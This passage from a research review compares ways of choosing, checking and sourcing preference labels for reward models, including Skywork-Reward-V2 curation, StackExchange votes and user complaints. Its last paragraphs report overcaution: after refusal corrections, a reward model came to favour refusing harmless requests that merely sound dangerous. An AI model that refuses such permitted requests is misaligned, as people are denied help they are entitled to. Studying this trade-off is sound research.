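On eight simulated tasks, ROVED matched an oracle-only method while using 50–80% fewer oracle queries. Choosing the queries at random gave worse results but could still beat the oracle-only method with the same number of queries, so the cheap labels account for part of the saving. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) applies a similar rule to language models, with a stronger AI judge in place of the oracle.

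| Method | Keeps the label | Reverses it without a check | Asks for a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLTHF (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues) | large positive margin | most negative margins | low margins, after the automatic reversals |
| Preference strength (Wang and colleagues) | positive average margin | lowest fifth | never |
| Small margins (Yang and colleagues) | no cheap labels | never | smallest predicted margin |
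| ROVED (Ghosh and colleagues) | reward model finds it likely | probability below 1 in 1,000 | everything in between, within the budget |

Mallen and Belrose also tried using uncertainty to choose which questions should get accurate labels, and Skywork's project looks for pairs that are hard for its reward model. But *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which acquired HH-RLHF labels in batches of 50, found that uncertainty-based selection lagged at first and caught up later, presumably because an untrained model's uncertainty is a poor guide to which labels would help.

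Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a rule that first picked the prompts on which the model's responses varied most, then the pairs with the largest predicted margins. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, the rule had no consistent advantage over random selection, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. This is a weak test of small-margin selection, since Yang and colleagues found that selecting large margins was worse than random. With one 2-billion-parameter model, however, random selection sometimes caused a collapse in general ability that the rule avoided.

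### Mistakes made with confidence

All these rules rely on doubt or disagreement to find errors, so, like repeated votes, they miss shared errors, which produce neither. If GPT-4o labelled the canal pair wrongly because it is biased towards polished answers, RLTHF would treat the label as one of the safest and keep it, and ROVED's rule would accept it too. Adding more reward models, as Wang and colleagues did, doesn't help if they all train on the same labels. Reversing labels by preference strength could even do harm, because the labels that a biased model rates as most likely to be wrong include correct ones that go against its bias.

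*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) looks directly for confident mistakes on maths and science problems. A model answers each problem eight times, and CoAct treats a response with the most common answer as preferred and one with the rarest answer as rejected. If the most common answer is frequent enough, CoAct normally uses the pair without checking it. But it also uses part of each round's 300 checks on these consistent pairs, choosing problems whose internal representations in the model are far from those of problems known to be labelled correctly.

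In the fourth round with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 83–87% of the consistent pairs chosen this way were wrong, depending on the dataset. Choosing the least consistent pairs within the same group found errors 70–74% of the time, and choosing at random found far fewer. Confident mistakes were therefore common enough to matter, and a model's confidence was a poor way to identify them. GPT-5 checked the pairs using the correct answers.

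Finding these mistakes didn't clearly produce a better model. CoAct raised accuracy on grade-school maths from 23.5% to 43.6%, while the best rival selection rule reached 39.4%. But the rivals trained only on checked pairs, while CoAct also used unchecked pairs and new problems. Without those additions, CoAct scored below the best rival on all three datasets, with 36.4% on grade-school maths. The paper's theoretical guarantee for mixing the two kinds of label assumes that the AI's errors are random.

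Distance from familiar problems is a reasonable warning sign when a model fails because a problem is unusual. It would probably miss the canal pair, because a question about a date resembles many others that the model gets right, and the mistake comes from the style of the response.

### Why some checks must be random

Suppose a developer has 10,000 cheap labels. On 2,000 of the pairs, a reward model gives the two responses similar scores, and half of those labels are wrong. On the other 8,000, its scores strongly agree with the labels, but 10% of the labels are wrong because the labeller and the reward model are both biased towards polished responses. Checking the 2,000 doubtful pairs lowers the overall error rate from 18% to 8%. The remaining 800 errors all favour the more polished response, and searching for more doubtful pairs won't find them.

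Checking a random 400 of the 8,000 confident pairs would turn up about 40 of those errors and measure their rate with a standard error of 1.5 points. The developer could also read those 40 pairs to see what they have in common and correct for it across the whole dataset. The developer can't use the doubtful pairs' 50% error rate to estimate the rate among the confident pairs. ABC-Align's theory also assumes that the verified pairs are drawn at random. If a developer verified only the doubtful pairs, the method would measure the bias on those and apply the same correction to all the others.

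RLTHF includes a small check of this kind. Before the first round, people review a sample of the pairs with large positive margins. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 pairs on HH-RLHF. If the reviewers often disagree with GPT-4o, the developer rewrites the model's instructions. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues never found frequent disagreement, but their simulated reviewers answered from the altered labels, so the check couldn't have exposed a mistake that most of the original raters shared.

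A developer can also combine targeted and random checks. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) gives every item some chance of a check, with a higher chance where the model is less certain, and then reweights the results. If $f_i$ is the cheap value for item $i$, $y_i$ the verified one, $\pi_i$ the chance of a check and $\xi_i$ is 1 for a checked item and 0 otherwise, the estimated average over $m$ items is

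$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[f_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - f_i)\right]$$

If each confident pair has a 2% chance of being checked, every error found counts as 50 in the estimate. In the example, the developer would find about 16 errors in 160 checks, for an estimate of 800 errors with a standard error of about 200. At a 0.2% chance, the developer would expect to find only one or two errors, each counting as 500, and the standard error would rise to about 630. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) also reports that extreme sampling probabilities make estimates highly variable. Confident pairs therefore need a reasonable share of the checks, even though most of those checks will reveal no error.

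## Large datasets: checked curation and millions of unchecked votes

Methods that look for doubtful labels tend to miss a reward model's confident mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* finds some of them by testing its reward model on pairs that people have already checked, then searching a much larger pool of 40 million preference pairs for similar ones. The pool came from more than 40 public sources, and over 99% of its pairs contained AI-written text. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), published the same year, instead trained reward models on 15 million pairs ranked by forum votes, without checking any of them. Both projects reported large improvements.

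### How Skywork stretched its human labels

Skywork's rules for annotators depended on the task. Annotators had to use a search engine to judge factual claims, so anyone rating the Suez Canal pair would have looked up the date. To judge code, they had a language model run it and check that it worked. A person always made the final decision.

Language models still did much of the checking. On objective questions, a model first marked each response correct or incorrect, and annotators could consult that verdict as they read. Some labels took only 10 seconds, too little time for a search, so the annotators must have relied on the model's verdict or on what they already knew.

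The project spread these labels across the pool in two stages. The first stage repeated the following steps eight times:

1. Language models describe each pair: the kind of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, and what a good response needs.
2. People label some pairs, the "gold" set, and language models label others, the "silver" set.
3. A reward model trains on the silver labels and takes a test on the gold ones.
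4. For every gold pair that the reward model ranks wrongly, a search retrieves eight similar pairs from the pool. If the model gives the right response a probability $p$ above 0.5, the search retrieves $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up, which is four at 60% and one at 90%.
5. Several language models vote on the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples.

This produced about 1 million pairs. The second stage involved no people. Skywork trained another reward model on the gold labels alone and used it to screen the rest of the pool. A pair could keep its original label without further work if that label agreed with the gold reward model and with either the best first-stage model or the AI judges. Skywork kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million.

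An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 on seven reward-model benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The Llama model still led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested it for biases in March 2026. Its high average was due only partly to the data, since a Qwen3 model of the same size averaged only 79.3 after training on the same pairs.

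### What human checking added

Skywork tracked how the average score changed over the eight rounds, using an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs:

| Labels used for training | Score at the start | Score after eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no curation | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI judges and a reward model, no human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
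| The same, plus discarded pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs then left the reward model no better than one trained on the starting data alone.

Random errors are an unlikely explanation for that failure. People who reviewed samples from the screening agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and with 92% of its reversals. If those rates applied to all 26 million kept pairs and all 14 million discarded ones, about 41% of the original labels were wrong by the reviewers' standard. By the rule for random errors, 12 million such labels should still be as useful as about 360,000 perfect ones. That is more than the 290,000 curated pairs that were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to overtake the previous best open reward model. The pairs can't simply have been redundant either, because curated pairs from the same pool did raise the score.

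The most direct evidence on verification comes from a smaller experiment. The same annotators labelled three subsets of the data in different ways, and Skywork measured how much each improved a reward model that started at 71.0:

| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, plus descriptions and guidelines for each pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
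| The full protocol, with search and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Skywork had first trained a reward model on each subset to check whether the subsets were equally useful, and the scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided judgment could therefore be zero. Guidelines scored 0.7 points higher than unaided judgment, which is barely more than the largest difference between subsets. The full protocol added another 2.1 points, a gain that is harder to dismiss, although Skywork reports only one score for each method.

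The experiment covered only the first of the eight rounds. It measured more than the accuracy of the human labels, because the AI judges used those labels as examples. The protocol may also have changed which pairs annotators discarded as undecidable.

Skywork also didn't compare the three methods at equal cost. If unaided judgments cost the least in its price range and checked ones the most, the same money would have bought seven times as many unaided labels as checked ones. We can't tell from the 12 million uncurated pairs whether the extra labels would have closed the gap, because most of those pairs came from AI models rather than quick human raters.

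### Agreement with whose labels?

Skywork also had different methods relabel its gold set and counted how often each reproduced the existing labels:

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

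*Skywork-Reward-V2* presents this as evidence that people and AI judges do best together. But the annotators who made the reference labels had used language models. If a model's output led an annotator to the wrong label, an unaided rater who answered correctly would be marked wrong, while a method that used similar models would probably repeat the mistake and be marked correct.

The subjective column shows a related problem. Examples from the gold set raised agreement on subjective pairs from 77% to 84%, though no search can establish which of two poems is better. The AI judges probably learned the tastes of Skywork's annotators. A developer may want that, but it differs from making fewer mistakes.

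Even at face value, the table makes a weaker case for checking than the training experiment does. If the gold labels are all correct, unaided judgment is wrong on 19% of objective pairs and the full protocol on 7%. If those errors were random, one label from the full protocol would be worth only 1.9 unaided labels. The ratio of their gains in training should then have been even smaller, since each extra bit of information usually adds less than the one before. Instead, the full protocol gained eight times as much as unaided judgment, and would still have gained about three times as much if the 0.6-point difference between subsets had worked entirely against the unaided labels. Shared errors among unaided raters would explain the larger ratio, but so could the protocol's effects on the AI judges and on which pairs annotators discarded.

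AI judges have also improved since Skywork began. In the first round, filtering with AI judges alone raised the score by 0.1 points. By the end of the project, the pooled verdicts of all the language models it had used, some of which could search the web, averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter reward model. The value of a human check in this project therefore depends on which AI judges it is compared with, and current judges are much stronger than any of these.

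### How many labels people checked

The paper says that humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, but its other figures suggest a much smaller number. A team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which comes to between 78,000 and 117,000 labels.

About 100,000 labels at $0.10 to $0.70 each would have cost $10,000 to $70,000, excluding the unpaid labelling by the paper's own authors. If the figure of 100,000 is right, people checked roughly one pair for every 260 in the final dataset.

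Skywork's budget advice recommends a similar number, about 100,000 gold labels, for $50,000 at $0.50 each. Its alternative combines 50,000 gold labels, 500,000 AI labels at 5 cents each, and several million automatically screened pairs at 1 cent each. But the first two items already use up the $50,000, and the screening would add tens of thousands of dollars.

### Fifteen million votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues got free preference labels from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down and the person who asked can accept one. They paired answers to the same question and treated the answer in each pair with more net votes as preferred, counting acceptance as an extra vote. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on the resulting 15 million pairs.

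They had first compared three forums by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. For two of the forums, they also tried removing pairs on which an existing reward model disagreed with the votes. The benchmark scores were:

| Source | Chatbot users' choices | Objective questions | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
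| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| StackExchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Quora, filtered | 62.2 | 62.9 | 76.1 | 85.4 | 74.4 |
| StackExchange, filtered | 63.5 | 64.1 | 76.3 | 84.9 | 73.5 |

StackExchange did best on every test, which Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute to the network's stricter quality control. Subject matter doesn't seem to be the reason, since pairs from its mathematics site alone gave nearly the same results, even on general conversation. Some voters have probably also tried the answer they vote for, particularly those who needed working code, so these labels may be better checked than clicks on a chatbot's replies.

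Filtering raised the Quora data to about the level of unfiltered StackExchange data but improved the StackExchange data only a little. So whether curation is worth paying for can depend on where the labels come from.

The size of the vote gap hardly mattered. Training on pairs separated by one or two votes gave an average score of 70.3 on the same five tests, compared with 70.7 for pairs separated by eleven or more. If random voting errors were the main problem, the wider gaps should have given clearly better labels. More votes on the same answers don't seem to remove whatever limits these labels.

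### What improved with more votes

The models improved at every size on tests with planted flaws, such as a false fact inserted into a good response or a polished answer to the wrong question. Their test loss fell as a power law, so each doubling of the data cut the loss by about the same percentage.

On objective tests, including maths, code and exam questions, the gains depended on model size. The smallest model did not improve on any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the hardest, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them.

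On subjective tests, more votes didn't help models of any size, and sometimes the loss rose. The labels for these tests came from chatbot users, GPT-4, and HelpSteer2, for which several trained annotators rated each response using written guidelines. More votes didn't help partly because the models came to give less weight to length and formatting, while some of the judges still rewarded both. When the researchers adjusted for style, results on the chatbot users' and GPT-4's labels changed considerably, but those on HelpSteer2 barely changed. This is some evidence that careful raters rely less on style than quick ones do. Even after the adjustment, more training data didn't improve the results.

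The chatbot users were sometimes wrong. In one test pair, a user asks whether $a \mid b$ and $c \mid d$ always imply $(a+c) \mid (b+d)$, where $a \mid b$ means that $a$ divides $b$ exactly. The user preferred a response that claimed to prove they do. The other response gave a counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The vote-trained model scored the counterexample higher and lost a point for disagreeing with the user. Wang, Lin and colleagues picked this case by hand, so it can't show how often users make such mistakes.

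The results on length seem to contradict the bias floor, because adding unchecked labels reduced the model's bias toward longer answers. Early in training, the model ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the preferred answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. Accuracy on pairs with a shorter preferred answer then rose steadily, while accuracy on the others stayed about the same.

But the model had been relying on length more than the voters did. Longer answers got somewhat more votes, and the half-trained model exaggerated that pattern because length is easy to detect. More data brought its reliance on length closer to the voters' but never below it. A reward model can therefore become less biased as it learns from biased labels, because more data can reduce its exaggeration of the labels' bias without removing the bias itself.

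### A few careful labels or many mixed ones

Wang, Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on preference datasets of different sizes, starting either from the vote-trained model or from the original language model. The smallest dataset was HelpSteer2, with about 7,000 pairs. Its labels were careful, though nothing in that description requires annotators to look up a claim. The largest was a mixture from a group called RLHFlow, with about 800,000 pairs. These are the accuracies of the 72-billion-parameter models, without any adjustment for style:

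| Test | HelpSteer2 only | Votes, then HelpSteer2 | RLHFlow only | Votes, then RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | 69.7% | 76.6% | 79.1% | 82.5% |
| Code | 61.2% | 69.3% | 71.9% | 72.8% |
| Exam questions | 70.0% | 74.7% | 78.5% | 79.3% |
| Planted factual errors | 77.5% | 76.0% | 77.1% | 75.6% |
| Polished but flawed responses | 76.3% | 85.8% | 83.2% | 81.9% |
| Chatbot users' choices | 62.2% | 65.5% | 67.6% | 68.3% |
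| Harmlessness | 69.0% | 70.1% | 63.7% | 62.7% |

Training on the 800,000 mixed labels gave much better results on maths, code and exam questions. Training on the 7,000 careful ones gave equally good results on planted factual errors and better results on harmlessness. But a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 alone scored only 52% on planted errors, close to guessing. Training on votes first raised that to 65%. A few thousand careful labels apparently weren't enough to stop the smaller model from judging answers by their appearance.

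At the prices Banerjee and colleagues used, 7,000 human pairs would cost about $9,000 and 800,000 synthetic pairs $8,000 to $16,000, so the two datasets might be closer in price than in size. These estimates are rough because each HelpSteer2 response received several paid ratings and the mixture includes human labels. The datasets also cover different prompts, so label quality isn't the only difference between the columns.

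Results from *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggest that HelpSteer2's main weakness is its small size or narrow range of topics. When Skywork trained a separate reward model on each of dozens of public datasets, the HelpSteer2 model averaged 63.6 and the RLHFlow mixture model 68.9. The model trained on HelpSteer3, a human-labelled successor with about 40,000 pairs that also covers science and code, averaged 68.2. Training on all the public datasets combined only matched the RLHFlow mixture's 68.9.

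Training on votes before careful labels removed about three-quarters of HelpSteer2's disadvantage on maths and code, and a little over half on exam questions. On polished but flawed responses, the combination beat the 800,000 mixed labels. The larger dataset gained much less from the votes. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained on votes before their own preference data, then ran reinforcement learning. Starting from votes improved the final language model by 1 to 8 points on their internal tests, but hardly at all on two of three public benchmarks.

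The votes may not account for all of this benefit. StackExchange answers contain a lot of correct maths and code, and a model trained on millions of them may learn those subjects as well as the preferences. Training on the same answers with shuffled votes would have separated the two effects, but the paper reports no such test.

An outside team has since found less benefit from starting with a vote-trained model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained reward models on 82,000 pairs, more than half of them from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The version that started from the vote-trained model led early on, but the version that started from ordinary Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct finished ahead on RewardBench, 95.2% to 94.1%. The ordinary model's existing instruction training may have helped it, and RewardBench leaves little room for improvement at that level. Still, the result fits the pattern in the table,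 where votes help most when careful labels are scarce.

### How both projects can be right

Skywork found that 12 million unchecked pairs were useless, while Wang, Lin and colleagues still saw gains on some tests after 15 million. Most of Skywork's pairs came from AI models, which often share the same mistakes. Wang, Lin and colleagues took theirs from StackExchange, a large, moderated community of people answering questions they cared about. They also found that filtering Quora votes helped a lot.

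Model size also matters. Skywork used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and at 7 billion the StackExchange votes had mixed effects on objective tests. Skywork's uncurated pairs might have helped a model nine times as large somewhat. The projects also used the unchecked data at different points. Skywork added it to a reward model that already had a good set of labels, while Wang, Lin and colleagues trained on it first and on the careful labels last, the order that had worked for Mallen and Belrose.

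The deeper disagreement is about what a discarded label means. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained models on the StackExchange pairs that their filter had removed. These models scored only 16–20% on RewardBench, so reversing their choices would have made them right 80–84% of the time. Skywork also found that discarded labels became useful once reversed, and concluded that the labels were wrong. Wang, Lin and colleagues instead concluded that the filter had sorted people's preferences by whether they matched its own, and they decided against filtering.

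Human review can help settle this. Skywork's reviewers agreed with 92% of the reversals made with the help of its gold-trained reward model, but with only 57–61% of those made by its older reward models. Reversing labels with an ordinary reward model would introduce roughly two errors for every three it fixed. The same procedure was reliable when the reward model was trained on human-checked labels, at least in the judgment of Skywork's own reviewers. Skywork's interpretation would fit a question about the canal's opening date, and the other interpretation a choice between two goldfish poems.

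### User complaints as labels

Votes are still used for tasks that have no correct answer to look up. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained its reference judge on preferences inferred from Reddit votes on stories. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used the messages people send after a chatbot replies, which are also free. They had a language model sort these by how satisfied the user seemed. In a sample of 10,000, about 82% expressed no opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. After dropping the unclear cases, they had 186,000 labelled responses.

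Peng and colleagues' larger reward model started from Qwen3-8B, as one of Skywork's did, which makes the two easy to compare. Skywork's version, trained on 26 million curated pairs, was clearly better at recognising correct answers in one set of objective tests, scoring 75.1% to 65.6%. But on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more attractive style, they were almost equal, at 70.1% and 69.7%. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. A user who has tried the advice knows whether it worked, which a rater reading it for a minute doesn't.

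Users also complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues had a language model look for these complaints and corrected 572 of them, about 0.3% of the dataset. Their smaller reward model scored a proper refusal higher in 90.4% of test pairs with the corrections, compared with 28.5% without them. Correct refusals are presumably rare in the data, so a few hundred complaints could account for most of what the model learned about them.

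The same corrections lowered the model's accuracy on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, which it should help with, from 97.0% to 72.0%. Average accuracy over the two tests still rose from 63% to 81%, so the check was well worthwhile, but the model went from a strong bias against refusing to a weaker bias towards refusing.
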